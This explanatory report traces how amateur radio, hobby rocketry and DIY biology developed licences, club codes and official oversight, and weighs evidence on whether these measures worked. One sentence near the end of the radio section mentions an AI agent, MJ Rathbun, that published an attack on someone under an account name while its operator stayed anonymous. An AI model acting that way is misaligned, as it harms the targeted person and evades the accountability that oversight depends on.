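The Act became unworkable in the 1920s because Congress had not foreseen broadcasting. Hundreds of stations began sending music and talk to the public, and Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover tried to fit them in by assigning wavelengths and hours and refusing some licences.

Two court rulings showed how little authority Hoover had. The Intercity Radio Company sent commercial telegrams from New York, and Hoover refused to renew its licence because its signals interfered with other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Secretary had to license any applicant who met the conditions in the Act. His only discretion was to select the wavelength likely to cause the least interference.

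The second ruling took away most of Hoover's remaining authority. The Zenith Radio Corporation had permission to broadcast from Chicago for two hours a week on a shared wavelength. It moved without permission to a wavelength that the United States had agreed to leave to Canada, and the government prosecuted. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1926), a federal court in Illinois found that the Act gave Hoover no power to impose such restrictions, so Zenith had committed no crime by ignoring them. The Justice Department then advised Hoover that the court was right.

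Broadcasters raised their power, changed frequency and drowned each other out. According to Continelli, amateurs did none of this, although by then their bands were also based on little more than an informal agreement with Hoover. Continelli suggests they held back because they respected Hoover, who had supported them, and knew they would need friends in Congress when it wrote a new law. Continelli also says they could legally have exceeded one kilowatt, but this is doubtful because Congress had set that limit in the Act itself.

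The Radio Act of 1927 set up a Federal Radio Commission that could classify stations, assign frequencies and refuse licences. The commission had to act in the "public interest, convenience or necessity". The Act also defined amateur radio in federal law for the first time, and the commission kept the existing amateur rules almost unchanged. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over its work in 1934.

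The 1912 Act failed because it required licences but gave officials too little discretion over who got them and on what terms. The numerical limits Congress set in the Act held up better than the limits it left to the Secretary.

### The licence today

The current rules for amateurs are in Part 97 of the FCC's regulations. *Amateur Radio Data* lists five classes of licence, but two of them, Novice and Advanced, survive only among people who already hold them. A newcomer can work up through the other three:

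| Class | Questions in its exam | Correct answers needed | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 35 | 26 | All amateur bands above 30 MHz and a little short wave |
| General | 35 | 26 | Most amateur short-wave frequencies |
| Amateur Extra | 50 | 37 | All amateur frequencies |

Applicants for each licence class must also pass the exams for the classes below it. The pass mark is about 74% for every exam. The examiners publish the full pool of questions in advance, and it must contain at least ten times as many questions as the exam uses. A determined applicant can pass partly by memorising the answers. The FCC dropped the last Morse code test in 2007.

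Amateurs run the exams. A 1982 law allowed the FCC to use volunteers, and each session now needs at least three volunteer examiners, who may not test their own close relatives. The FCC issues the licence, which lasts ten years.

Each licence comes with a call sign, which the operator must send at the end of each contact and at least every ten minutes during one. Anyone who hears it can look up the holder's name and mailing address in a public database. With narrow exceptions, amateurs may not use codes to hide the meaning of what they send, so a listener can usually also tell what a station is doing.

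The general power limit is 1,500 watts at the transmitter's output, with lower limits on some bands. Amateurs must also use no more power than a contact needs, a rule that dates from 1912. Within these limits they may design, build and modify their own transmitters without FCC approval, though makers of certain amplifiers do need it. The government tests operators but mostly does not test their equipment. If a home-built transmitter emits energy outside its band, the licence holder must fix it.

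Part 97 also allows only certain kinds of station to operate with nobody at the controls, such as repeaters, which pick up weak signals and retransmit them. A licensed person is still responsible for each one, and it must stop if the FCC says it is transmitting improperly.

The licensing exam has evidently not kept amateur radio small. The United States had about 707,000 licensed amateurs in November 2012 and has had roughly 750,000 in recent years.

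### Catching offenders

An operator who breaks the rules on purpose won't send a correct call sign, but can't hide the signal. Two receivers in different places can each use a directional antenna to find the bearing from which it arrives, and the transmitter lies near the point where the two lines cross. The sideways error grows with distance:

$$\text{error} \approx d \tan\theta$$

where *d* is the distance to the transmitter and *θ* the error in the bearing. At 50 kilometres, a bearing that is two degrees off misses by about 1.7 kilometres. Searchers then drive closer and repeat the measurement until they reach a particular building. Short, irregular transmissions and moving vehicles make this much harder.

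Volunteers do much of the listening. Under an agreement with the FCC, the ARRL trains volunteer monitors, who record what they hear and report both good and bad operating. They cannot punish anyone. The ARRL passes serious cases to the FCC, which usually starts with a letter. If the behaviour continues, the FCC can propose a fine or move to revoke the licence.

In one of the most serious recent cases, a licensed amateur broke in on a radio channel that the US Forest Service was using to direct aircraft and crews against a wildfire near Elk River, Idaho. He did so eight times over two days in July 2021 to talk about hazards near a radio site, and said later that he had been trying to help. A fire official had to leave the operation to find him and tell him to stop. In 2022 the FCC proposed a fine of $34,000.

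The accused person can respond to a proposed fine before the FCC decides whether to impose it. If the FCC imposes the fine and the person still doesn't pay, the Justice Department has to go to court to collect. The man in Idaho had passed his exam, and getting licensed had given him the skill to transmit on a channel outside the amateur bands, but he lacked the judgement to stay off it.

The FCC typically proposes only a few fines against amateurs in a year. It is impossible to tell from fines alone whether nearly all of the around 750,000 licence holders follow the rules or the FCC pursues only the worst cases.

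### Licence, clubs or physics?

In 1907, officials at the Washington Navy Yard knew that someone was jamming them but could do nothing about it. Licensing solved this problem by letting officials prosecute offenders and revoke the licences of those who held them. Call signs also made ordinary mistakes easy to trace. It is much less clear whether the exam itself reduced interference, because it was easy from the start, many early amateurs skipped it, and nobody measured interference before and after.

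Other changes also reduced interference after 1912. Moving amateurs to 200 metres would have protected ships even if the amateurs had learned nothing. In the 1920s, continuous-wave transmitters replaced spark transmitters, and their signals took up a much narrower range of frequencies, so better engineering accounts for some of the reduction.

The disorder of 1926 comes closest to separating the effect of the law from that of the clubs. Broadcasters and amateurs both had licences when the legal limits on them suddenly weakened. The broadcasters, who could make money from a stronger signal, stopped keeping to the old limits, while the amateurs, who had a national league and feared losing their bands, apparently kept to them. Continelli is an amateur and may flatter the hobby, but the comparison suggests that a licence works best on people who already belong to something they want to protect.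 Citizens band radio, whose users ignored their licences in huge numbers in the 1970s, supports the same conclusion.

Both the clubs and the FCC have relied on being able to trace a radio signal to its source. Volunteers can monitor a band from home because every offence on it is audible, and they can take bearings to find the transmitter even when the call sign is false. Direction finding could not have located the computer that ran the AI agent MJ Rathbun, which published its attack under an account name. Its operator stayed anonymous even after coming forward.

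## How did rocket hobbyists make their hobby safer?

American rocket hobbyists wrote most of their own rules, starting in the late 1950s, unlike American radio amateurs, whose first rules came from Congress. Fire officials later wrote many of the rocket hobbyists' rules into law. The hobby's most important safety measure was to move its most dangerous job, making the motor, from hobbyists' garages to factories.

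### Match heads and water pipe

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, thousands of young Americans took up rocketry "with or without parental permission" (Brown, 1958, *These Rocketeers Play Safe*). They packed anything that would burn into any tube they could find. A 14-year-old in Texas stuffed a water pipe with match heads and was permanently disfigured when it blew up. In New England, a rocket that had seemed dead reignited and nearly killed two youngsters. Two teenagers in San Angelo, Texas, filled a two-foot copper tube with zinc dust and sulphur, lit it and ran. According to Time's *The Young Rocketeers*, it exploded when they went back to see what had gone wrong, but they escaped with minor injuries.

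Zinc and sulphur were a popular fuel because they were easy to buy and left a spectacular cloud of smoke. Solid fuel produces gas as its exposed surface burns. A crack exposes more surface, so gas forms faster and the pressure can burst the tube. Someone packing fuel by hand could easily leave a flaw unnoticed. Brown reports that loosely packed fuel fizzled and tightly packed fuel exploded. An explosion turned a metal tube into shrapnel.

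Some amateurs managed these risks. The Reaction Research Society, a California club whose members packed their own fuel into metal tubes, had tested or flown more than 300 rockets in 15 years without an accident. But it had a 40-acre site in the Mojave Desert, where members fired rockets by remote control from a concrete blockhouse while spectators sheltered in trenches a thousand feet from the pad. Few teenagers had a site like this. Connecticut banned amateur rocketry, and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that writes model fire codes, urged other states to pass laws.

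### One builder in seven?

In these years, home-made rockets reportedly killed or maimed one in seven of the people who tried to build them. The claim goes back at least to *Birds in the Hand*, Time's report on the 1966 national meet of the National Association of Rocketry (NAR). Time attributed the figure to an NAR estimate for "eight years ago", or about 1958, and did not explain how the NAR had arrived at it.

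The estimate is hard to believe. Brown's "thousands" of rocket builders implies at least 2,000 people, and one in seven of them would be about 290 dead or maimed. The same Time article reports that zinc and sulphur blinded and burned "dozens", but gives no number for people hurt by exploding pipes. Nobody had counted the builders, so a rate couldn't be calculated. The claim also doesn't specify whether the risk applied to one launch, one year or a whole childhood.

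The injuries were real and some were terrible, but the estimate of one in seven is probably much too high. The NAR had a motive to make home-made motors look as dangerous as possible, since it promoted the alternative. The Reaction Research Society's clean record doesn't disprove the estimate, because a supervised club with a blockhouse was far from typical.

### Paper rockets and factory motors

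G. Harry Stine ran range operations at a naval missile facility at White Sands, New Mexico, and answered letters from young people who wanted to build rockets. According to the Museum of Flight's *Harry Stine*, an article he wrote on rocket safety in 1957 brought a letter from Orville Carlisle, who had invented a small paper rocket called the Rock-A-Chute. Stine advised Carlisle on propellant and safety, and the two started Model Missiles, the first manufacturer of model rockets and their motors. Stine founded the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) in the same year.

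Vernon Estes then developed a machine that mass-produced motors for a company called Model Missiles. That company soon went out of business, and Estes's own firm took over the market, according to Gizmodo's *The Dangerous Origins of Model Rocketry*. By 1966 a motor cost as little as 25 cents, so most teenagers had little reason to make their own.

Even so, the hobby did not ban home-made motors at once. In *Be Smart! Be Safe!*, Stine (1958) published a code of 15 rules that allowed them. Builders had to study the subject in a library, work under an adult's supervision and wear a face shield. The code banned liquid fuels and a list of unstable chemicals. Stine gave a reason for every rule, because he thought it did no good to forbid something without explaining why. He also advised against zinc and sulphur, which he called "simply lousy" as a propellant.

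By 1966 the NAR's code called for factory-made motors. This stricter rule came after cheap factory-made motors had gone on sale, which probably made it much easier to accept. Stine had a commercial interest in banning home-made motors because he had helped found a company that sold factory-made ones, but his 1958 code was more lenient than that interest would suggest. Estes' *Safety Code* (1970), a later version that the NAR approved, ended with a pledge for customers to sign.

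The code also protected people by specifying wood and paper for the rocket itself. The NAR's executive director told Time that even if a motor exploded, "you get nothing but confetti".

### From club rules to law

Factory-made motors are safer only if they are made properly, so the NAR tests new motors against an NFPA standard, re-tests them later and collects reports of malfunctions (National Association of Rocketry's *Rocket Safety*). One requirement is that the casing of a motor in the model-rocket range get no hotter than 200°C, according to *Launch Fever*, a collection of columns by the chairman of the NAR's safety committee (Lubliner, 2024).

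The clubs also provide somewhere to fly. Schools, parks and farmers often want insurance before they will lend a field, and the NAR covers its members for $5 million of liability and can cover the landowner too. The other large American club, the Tripoli Rocketry Association, bases its insurance on compliance with its *Tripoli Unified Safety Code* (2024). One careless flyer can therefore put a whole club's field and insurance at risk, which gives the other members a strong reason to intervene. At each launch, a range safety officer can refuse to let a rocket fly, and nobody can overrule that decision.

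The clubs' rules gradually entered the law. The NFPA's code for model rocketry dates to 1968, and its code for larger, high-power rockets began in the early 1980s. The codes have legal force only where a state or city has adopted them, but most states have adopted the one for model rockets. The NAR has two members on the NFPA committee that maintains the codes, alongside Tripoli, motor manufacturers, insurers, testing laboratories and enforcement officials. Stine served on the committee for twenty years.

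The NFPA and the NAR influence each other's rules. The NFPA amended its *Code for High Power Rocketry* (2008) in response to an NAR safety study, for example by changing the distances for spectators. The NAR's safety codes are now short versions of the NFPA's, written so that children can use them. This arrangement gives the people who make and fly rockets considerable power over the rules, but it also gives officials and insurers a chance to object, which they would not have if the clubs wrote the rules alone.

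Federal regulators also accommodated the hobby. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a model rocket by the same limits as the NAR, which are a total weight of 1,500 grams, 125 grams of propellant and no substantial metal parts. Estes' *Summary of Modroc Regulations* (2012) explains that the FAA imposes few restrictions on such rockets as long as they don't endanger people, property or other aircraft. The Consumer Product Safety Commission exempted the motors from its list of banned hazardous substances, so shops can sell them to children. The clubs had more trouble with explosives law and fought a long lawsuit over the propellant in larger motors.

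### The model-rocket code today

The National Association of Rocketry's *Model Rocket Safety Code* has eleven rules, and manufacturers include it with every kit and motor sold in the United States. Its main requirements match the ways in which a launch can go wrong:

| Danger | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| The motor bursts | Certified factory-made motors, which the flyer must not alter; no metal in the nose, body or fins |
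| The motor fires while someone is close | Electrical ignition with a safety interlock and a switch that springs back to "off"; a 60-second wait after a misfire |
| The rocket flies towards people | A launch within 30 degrees of vertical; people at least 15 feet away for D motors and smaller, and 30 feet for larger ones |
| The rocket falls too fast | A parachute, streamer or similar device |
| The rocket hits an aircraft or starts a fire | No launches into clouds or near aircraft; no dry grass close to the pad |
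| The rocket lands somewhere dangerous | No attempt to recover it from power lines or tall trees |

Some of these rules have barely changed since Stine's 1958 version, which already required electrical ignition and the same maximum angle.

The letters on motors indicate their total impulse, a measure of how much push a motor delivers over its whole burn:

$$I = \bar{F} \times t$$

where $\bar{F}$ is the average thrust in newtons and *t* the burn time in seconds. Each letter allows twice as much impulse as the one before. If A is letter 1, B is letter 2 and so on, the upper limit for letter *n* is

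$$I_{\max} = 2.5 \times 2^{\,n-1}\ \text{newton-seconds}$$

An A motor can deliver up to 2.5 newton-seconds and a G motor up to 160. Larger motors require larger fields, with a minimum dimension of 100 feet for an A, 400 feet for a C and 1,000 feet for a G. A model rocket may carry more than one motor, but their combined impulse can't exceed 320 newton-seconds.

### The three high-power levels

Anyone who wants to fly something bigger needs a high-power certification from a club. The NAR has three levels, which National Association of Rocketry's *High Power Rocketry Certifications* sets out:

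| Level | Motors the flyer may buy and use | Upper limit per motor (newton-seconds) | How an adult member qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H and I | 640 | A successful flight on an H or I motor |
| 2 | J, K and L | 5,120 | Level 1, a written exam, and a successful flight on a J, K or L motor |
| 3 | M, N and O | 40,960 | Level 2, a log of at least three Level 2 flights, reviews of the new rocket's design and construction, and a successful flight |

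The largest O motor has 128 times the total impulse allowed in a model rocket.

Candidates for Level 1 must be at least 18 and build their own rocket, though they may use a kit. Under the National Association of Rocketry's *Level 1 HPR Certification Procedures*, certified members who are not related to the candidate inspect the rocket and ask questions about it, such as where its centre of gravity is and how the candidate knows it will fly straight. They watch the flight in person, since a video doesn't count, and then examine the rocket, which should generally be fit to fly again without repair. A separate programme lets members aged 14 to 17 fly H and I motors under extra conditions.

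The Level 2 exam has 40 questions, and a candidate needs 35 correct answers. As with the amateur radio exam, candidates can study the questions in advance, here from a pool of 100 (National Association of Rocketry's *Level 2 HPR Certification Procedures*). A radio amateur can now qualify on a written exam alone, but a rocket flyer also has to show other people a working rocket.

A flyer who falsifies an application loses the certification, and witnesses who falsify one can lose their membership. Certification also lapses if the member stops paying dues. Buyers generally need certification to obtain the larger motors. The NAR accepts that the programme is "not foolproof", since one good flight doesn't guarantee that the next will be safe.

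### How safe is the hobby?

The NAR's safety page, *Rocket Safety*, gives a total of more than 500 million model rocket launches since 1957, but nobody has counted them. Estes' *Is model rocketry safe* says the exact number is impossible to know, but also says that Estes motors alone have powered over 500 million safe launches. If that were right, the total for all manufacturers should be higher than the NAR's figure.

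The number has also stayed the same for a long time. The National Association of Rocketry's handout *Sport Rocketry*, which appears to date from about 2007, already gave "well over 500 million" launches and a rate of more than 12 million a year. At that rate, the total would have grown by over 200 million since then. A total in the hundreds of millions is plausible, because 12 million launches a year for fifty years would make 600 million. But the figure is a rough minimum from organisations that promote the hobby, and it can't support a precise accident rate.

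The same public handout states that no sport rocket flight had ever caused a death. That wording leaves out people who died trying to retrieve a rocket. The National Association of Rocketry's *Safety in Sport Rocketry* (2013), a training briefing for safety officers, reports that five people had died in ten years while trying to retrieve rockets from power lines. A later version (2018) gives four deaths in ten years.

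In November 2015 a falling rocket killed Mike Bentley, an experienced Scout leader, at a Scout rocketry event in California. He and another adult had launched their rockets at the same time. While Bentley watched his own, the other rocket arced over, came down without a parachute and hit him in the face. The National Association of Rocketry (2015) told its members that both rockets had probably met the code's weight and power limits and that people had stood at least close to the required distance. It could not establish which motors the other rocket had used or whether the flyers had followed the whole code.

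The best figures on failures come from the clubs' own launches. An NAR committee reviewed 6,169 flights in 2005 and found that 8.5% had failed. About three-quarters of the failures involved the recovery system. Usually the parachute didn't open or the rocket came apart. About one flight in fifty ended as a "lawn dart", a rocket that falls nose first with no parachute. Motors that burst or otherwise failed catastrophically caused only 6% of the failures, or about one in 200 flights. A separate study of 5,092 flights at a Virginia-area club found catastrophic motor failures in about one in 100.

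These figures are good evidence that the move to factory motors worked. Most failures now come from the parts that hobbyists still build or pack themselves. In 1958, according to Brown, only about half the rockets on a typical launch day at the Reaction Research Society were complete successes, although its rockets were more experimental and its standard for success may have been stricter. The NAR's data also come from supervised club ranges, and nobody collects similar records for children who launch rockets in a park.

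A failure is much more serious when the rocket is large. The energy of a falling rocket is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. A 40-pound rocket that descends at 30 feet per second under an open parachute has about 760 joules, roughly the same as a bullet from a .357 Magnum. The 2013 briefing estimates more than 15,000 joules for a failed Level 3 rocket that fell back near the launch area without a parachute. It missed the crowd.

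Independent injury data are scarce. For *Model rocket engine burn injuries* (1994), Lynch, Bellian and colleagues searched a federal database of injuries treated in emergency rooms and found 18 burns from model rocket sets and motors between 1975 and 1992. Children aged 11 to 15 were most at risk, often because they misused the products. Lynch and colleagues considered the regulations inadequate and wanted a legal age limit and better labels.

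The eighteen reports in eighteen years came from only a sample of hospitals, so the national number must have been higher. The study also covered only burns, not eye injuries from launch rods or injuries to people hit by falling rockets. It suggests that burns from factory motors were uncommon, but it can't confirm the NAR's claim that rocketry is safer than almost any other sport, because nobody has reliable figures for both injuries and flights.

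### People who still mix their own

The NAR doesn't allow home-made motors at its launches. Tripoli allows them, and calls them "research motors", but only for members certified at Level 2 or above. They can't use a motor bigger than their certification permits, and they have to earn that certification with factory motors.

Tripoli also controls what goes into a research motor. Members may use composite propellants, which mix an oxidiser into a carbon-based polymer, or certain sugars with potassium nitrate. They may also build hybrid motors that use nitrous oxide. Other types need the board's approval, including the zinc and sulphur of the 1950s. Metal casings must be made of a soft metal such as aluminium, and Tripoli forbids plastics that break into sharp pieces, such as PVC. Nobody may fly a research motor that its maker has sold for a profit. People must stand at least 100 feet from a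 rocket with a single J motor and 1,500 feet from one with a single O motor.

Westword's *5…4…3…2…1…HEADS UP*, written when federal regulators were just beginning to notice high-power rocketry, put the number of people building liquid or hybrid rockets in garages at a few hundred. They were doing the most dangerous work in the hobby, and they mostly belonged to small, discreet clubs outside the big two, including the Reaction Research Society.

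The clubs have little power over people who don't need them. They can bar an offender from their launches and withdraw a certification, so an ambitious flyer could lose the field, the insurance and access to large motors. But someone flying small motors in a nearby park needs none of these. After Bentley's death, the NAR admitted that it had "no standing" in the matter because, as far as it knew, none of its members had taken part. It could only contact the police and witnesses and advise its own members to be careful. The police did not open a criminal investigation.

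FAA rules and state fire codes still apply to people outside the clubs. But officials have to find out about a launch before they can act on it, and a small rocket may be in the air for less than a minute. They may not learn that someone is mixing fuel in a garage until there is a fire or an explosion.

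## What restrains people who do biology at home?

Neighbours are far less likely to notice a flask of engineered bacteria in a spare room than a rocket launch. The United States, unlike some European countries, doesn't ban gene editing outside licensed laboratories. American hobbyists mostly follow the rules of the shared laboratories where they work, and the difficulty of biology has limited what they can do. Both restraints are much weaker for a skilled person who works alone.

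### What hobbyists do

*DIY biology* is biology done outside universities, companies and government laboratories. According to *About DIYbio.org*, it became an organised hobby in May 2008, when about 25 people met in a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to ask whether molecular biology could be a pastime. The network they started, DIYbio.org, wanted safety norms in place before the hobby spread. Its *Safety* page lists amateur radio and rocketry among the hobbies that had already developed their own codes.

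Many of the hobbyists surveyed for *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) were still learning the basics. In the previous two years 45% had added a gene to bacteria, but only 13% had synthesised a gene. The survey covered 359 people, 82% of them from the United States. The report compared its results with fears in the press. The Wall Street Journal had asked in 2009 whether "biohackers" threatened national security, and The Atlantic had described a future plot to kill the president with a designer virus.

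Nearly all of them worked at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest of four levels, which covers organisms that don't cause disease and allows work on an open bench. Of the 210 people who answered a question about this, 12 had done Level 2 work, which requires more precautions. Most of the 12 had used human cell lines, which are harmless in themselves but can carry infections.

Estimates of the hobby's size depend on who counts as a hobbyist. In 2013 Grushkin and colleagues knew of at least 14 community laboratories in Europe and North America, and DIYbio.org's message board had 3,300 members. Brookings' *Do-it-yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* (2017) reported nearly 30,000 people at more than 50 American spaces, but that total included "enthusiasts" and "followers", many of whom may never have done an experiment.

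The surveys suggest that most DIY biologists have formal training, although Brookings also wrote that most had little or none. In the 2013 survey, 19% of respondents had a doctorate-level degree and another 27% had a master's. *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 76% had a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one. Trained people may be more likely to answer a survey about their hobby, so the true share could be lower.

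The same bias affects the most reassuring result from 2013, that only 8% of respondents worked exclusively at home, because people who avoid the community are the least likely to answer its surveys. Grushkin also co-founded Genspace, a community laboratory in Brooklyn, and so had an interest in correcting the hobby's public image. The survey is good evidence about people who take part in the community, but it can't rule out a hidden group of home experimenters.

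### The codes of 2011

DIYbio.org organised two meetings in 2011 to write a code of ethics. In May, delegates from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met at the London School of Economics. In July, members of North American groups, including Genspace and the Californian laboratory BioCurious, met in San Francisco. Each meeting produced a draft, and DIYbio.org reprints both in its *Code of Ethics*.

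The North Americans and Europeans both included five principles: open access to biotechnology, transparency, education, safety and peaceful purposes. The North Americans added respect for the environment and a defence of tinkering as a path to innovation. The Europeans added five more, including modesty ("Know you don't know everything") and accountability for one's actions. They also wrote that biotechnology "must" be used only for peaceful purposes, while the North Americans wrote "should".

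Both codes give the same safety rule, "Adopt safe practices." The model rocket code is more specific about how far a flyer must stand from the pad and how long to wait after a misfire. Biologists could tell whether they had broken a rule that specific, but two hobbyists could disagree in good faith about whether a practice is safe. Neither code specifies who would settle the disagreement or what would happen to the person found to be wrong.

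DIYbio.org calls the codes aspirational and invites groups to adapt them. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (2023) quotes a 2013 description of the North American code as a "soft" yet binding way to establish common values, but it is hard to see what makes the code binding.

Nobody has formally revised either code since 2011. Scientists first described the gene-editing tool CRISPR the following year. It soon made precise changes to DNA much cheaper and easier, and it has caused more concern about the hobby than any other technique. Neither code mentions experiments on oneself.

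Some hobbyists were also suspicious of precaution in general. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* recounts that the programmer Meredith Patterson, in her *Biopunk Manifesto* of 2010, accepted responsibility for the effects of her research on other people but rejected the precautionary principle as paternalistic. Grushkin and colleagues found a more divided community. Three-quarters of respondents opposed additional government oversight at the time, but 43% thought there should be some in the future.

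### Inside a community laboratory

Individual labs set the rules that affect daily work. At Genspace, the directors assess each new member and each proposed project for safety. When they lack the expertise, they consult a committee of university professors and biosafety officers. BioCurious requires everyone who uses its wet laboratory, even experienced professionals, to take a safety orientation, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. BioCurious also has a list of approved organisms, and anyone who wants to work with any other organism must apply to a safety committee, which can approve, change or reject the experiment.

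Directors at most community laboratories also approve the materials that members buy, bring in or take away. Most of these spaces allow only Level 1 work and don't allow animals. Many have rules against experiments on people, as Zettler, Guerrini and Sherkow (2019) note in *Regulating genetic biohacking*. Members usually work near each other, so someone may notice if a project turns into something the directors didn't approve.

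These controls work because most hobbyists need the laboratory. In 2013 a membership cost about $85 to $100 a month and gave access to mentors and to equipment that few people could afford at home. *LABraries* (Chappell et al., 2025) describes a student team that moved to BioCurious when Stanford's laboratories closed and later won a gold medal at iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition. A member who is expelled loses the equipment, the mentors and a business address, which some DNA suppliers require.

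However, a director who rejects a project at a community laboratory cannot stop the member from doing it at home. In the 2013 survey, 38% of respondents worked in more than one place, and some carried parts of their experiments back and forth.

The bigger weakness is a shortage of people. Eireiner interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany between 2020 and 2022. Most of the British organisers had full-time jobs and ran their laboratories in their spare time. Beginners needed a lot of individual training, but few qualified volunteers were available to give it. Several British laboratories had closed, and others were what long-standing members called "zombie spaces", which looked active online but didn't answer messages. Eireiner found dozens of unanswered posts from newcomers, and British regulators reported the same problem. Organisers who can't keep up with messages are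 unlikely to be reviewing experiments carefully. High rents and the pandemic caused much of the laboratories' decline.

Outside help has also been temporary. In January 2013, DIYbio.org and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, launched Ask a Biosafety Expert with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Any hobbyist could send in a safety question, and a volunteer biosafety professional would answer it for free. The service was most useful to people whose laboratory had no safety committee, or who had no laboratory. It ran for several years. DIYbio.org's short accounts of it don't explain why it ended, but it relied on volunteers and foundation money, neither of which was guaranteed to last.

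### The FBI makes friends

American hobbyists had reason to be wary of the FBI. In 2004 its agents investigated Steven Kurtz, an artist who kept a DNA-copying machine and harmless soil bacteria at home. His legal ordeal lasted until 2008, and Zimmer (2009), in *The Worry of Biohacking*, called it Kafkaesque.

From 2009 the FBI tried a friendlier approach. Edward You, an agent in its biological threats unit, told the Combating Terrorism Center in *A View from the CT Foxhole* that the FBI had been aware of DIY laboratories since they first emerged in large numbers and had been engaging with them. It held meetings with prominent hobbyists in 2011 and 2012 and paid for people to attend. *DIYbio and the "New FBI"* (Scroggins, 2013) reports that at the 2012 meeting, held over three days in Walnut Creek, California, agents repeatedly told guests that they worked for the "new FBI" and not the "old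 FBI".

The agents learned what ordinary hobby biology looks like, which made them less likely to overreact to a false alarm. The hobbyists got the name of someone to call if a member behaved suspiciously, and a chance to meet each other, which their laboratories could rarely afford to arrange. By 2013 most directors of American community laboratories had a relationship with a local agent, according to Grushkin and colleagues.

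European hobbyists were more sceptical about the FBI's intentions. A contact at the bureau is of little use to a laboratory in Paris, and an American police agency's interest in foreign hobbyists can look more like intelligence-gathering than safety advice.

Even in the United States, the arrangement depends on someone noticing a suspicious person and deciding to report them. Megan Palmer, a biosecurity researcher, told Vice that the FBI's relationship with hobbyists had not yet faced a "triggering event", such as an incident that would force the bureau to investigate them. The FBI was also looking for terrorists rather than beginners who dispose of waste carelessly.

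Canada gave the job to its public health agency, which organised national meetings for DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020. The Canadians Eireiner interviewed warmly praised the agency, partly because it had added no new rules. The agency had won their trust, but their praise doesn't show whether they had become any safer.

### Has self-regulation worked?

For *DIY CRISPR* (2019), Guerrini, Spencer and Zettler examined the law and drew on interviews with 38 people, including hobbyists, their supporters, critics and outside observers. They concluded that self-regulation was working "reasonably well thus far" in discouraging dangerous uses of gene editing on humans, but they expected risky experiments to become more common as more people learned the technique. Existing American laws might cover many of these experiments, but nobody had tested those laws on hobbyists.

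The Cambridge researcher Lalitha Sundaram takes a similar view in *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories* (2021). According to a summary from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, debates about regulation tend to ignore the oversight that DIY laboratories already have. Sundaram also asks whether official oversight necessarily makes a laboratory safer, which is a fair question because universities have accidents too.

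Several of Eireiner's Canadian interviewees thought serious misconduct was unlikely because a person could hardly succeed at DIY biology without the community's help. One said that community laboratories were too small for the kinds of mistakes and crimes that happen at universities. But Eireiner found the interviewees through networking events, community laboratories and other interviewees, so anyone who had succeeded without the community would have been hard to find. Eireiner acknowledges that people who work alone may be underrepresented.

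Interviews can show what hobbyists believe and how they say they behave, but not how often accidents happen, because an accident rate requires a count of experiments as well as accidents. The absence of a known disaster is encouraging, but hobbyists mostly use harmless organisms and would rarely cause a disaster even if they were careless.

In early 2020 thousands of people joined Just One Giant Lab, an online platform where volunteers worked on tests, treatments and protective equipment for Covid-19. Some early proposals would have brought the virus into laboratories that weren't equipped for it. Experienced members objected, and within weeks a ten-member biosafety board had published fifteen pages of guidelines, in which it told volunteers not to test anything on humans or animals without the proper approvals.

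The board could have demanded to review every project, but most members preferred only to give advice. They doubted that volunteers would accept their authority, and some worried about being legally liable if a project they had approved hurt someone. Volunteer regulators commonly face these problems, and rocket clubs can manage them partly because their members pay for insurance.

### Josiah Zayner's injection

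In October 2017 Josiah Zayner led a conference workshop on how people can genetically modify themselves. An audience member asked what was stopping Zayner from trying it. Zayner picked up a syringe and self-injected in the forearm while the talk streamed online. According to Guerrini and colleagues, the syringe supposedly contained CRISPR material that would switch off a gene and promote muscle growth. One CRISPR expert said effective editing would need more sophisticated materials.

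Zayner had a doctorate in molecular biophysics, had worked at NASA, and ran The ODIN, a company that sold genetic engineering kits. An exam in biology or laboratory safety would not have stopped Zayner. Zayner also had materials, money and an audience, so expulsion from a community laboratory would have changed nothing. The NAR had the same difficulty with rocket flyers who never joined a club.

Many other hobbyists criticised Zayner. The founder of one community laboratory worried that a "cavalier" attitude to safety would lead to rules restricting everyone's access to biotechnology. The Canadians in Eireiner's study brought Zayner up unprompted and insisted that their own work was different. One was pleased that the regulators seemed to "recognise we're not Josiah Zayner".

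Eireiner describes the injection as a homemade herpes treatment, apparently confusing it with a stunt by another biohacker, Aaron Traywick, a few months later. The mix-up suggests why community laboratories were so worried, since outsiders can easily judge the whole hobby by one person's stunt.

The immediate physical risk was to Zayner, but others could copy the injection. Zayner reported receiving "literally hundreds" of emails within days from people who wanted to do the same. Zayner later regretted making the injection look like a stunt and said that others had gone on to inject themselves with "gene therapies" that had little scientific basis. Disapproval may have contributed to that change of mind, but the change came after the video had circulated.

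The government had more power than the hobbyists but used little of it. In November 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that any use of CRISPR editing in humans was gene therapy and so subject to its rules. Zettler and colleagues report that, as of July 2019, the agency had taken no public enforcement action against any biohacker for genome editing.

Just One Giant Lab faced a similar case later in 2020. RaDVaC, a group that had published instructions for a Covid-19 vaccine people could make and give to themselves, was interested in joining the platform. After a video call with the platform's leaders and two members of the biosafety board, RaDVaC stopped taking part. People involved remember the outcome differently, and some say the guidelines helped them refuse. The platform protected its reputation and denied RaDVaC a new audience, but the instructions were already on RaDVaC's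 website.

### Stricter rules, or more hobbyists in view?

The geneticist George Church has proposed licences for DIY synthetic biologists. The best argument for stricter oversight is that a living organism can spread after its maker has lost control of it. In 2013 a group in California raised almost $500,000 online to create a glowing plant and promised engineered seeds to more than 6,000 backers. The seeds would not have been subject to federal oversight because of the method the group planned to use, and backers could have planted them anywhere in the country. No official had to approve the plan, although the plant was probably not dangerous and the project eventually failed.

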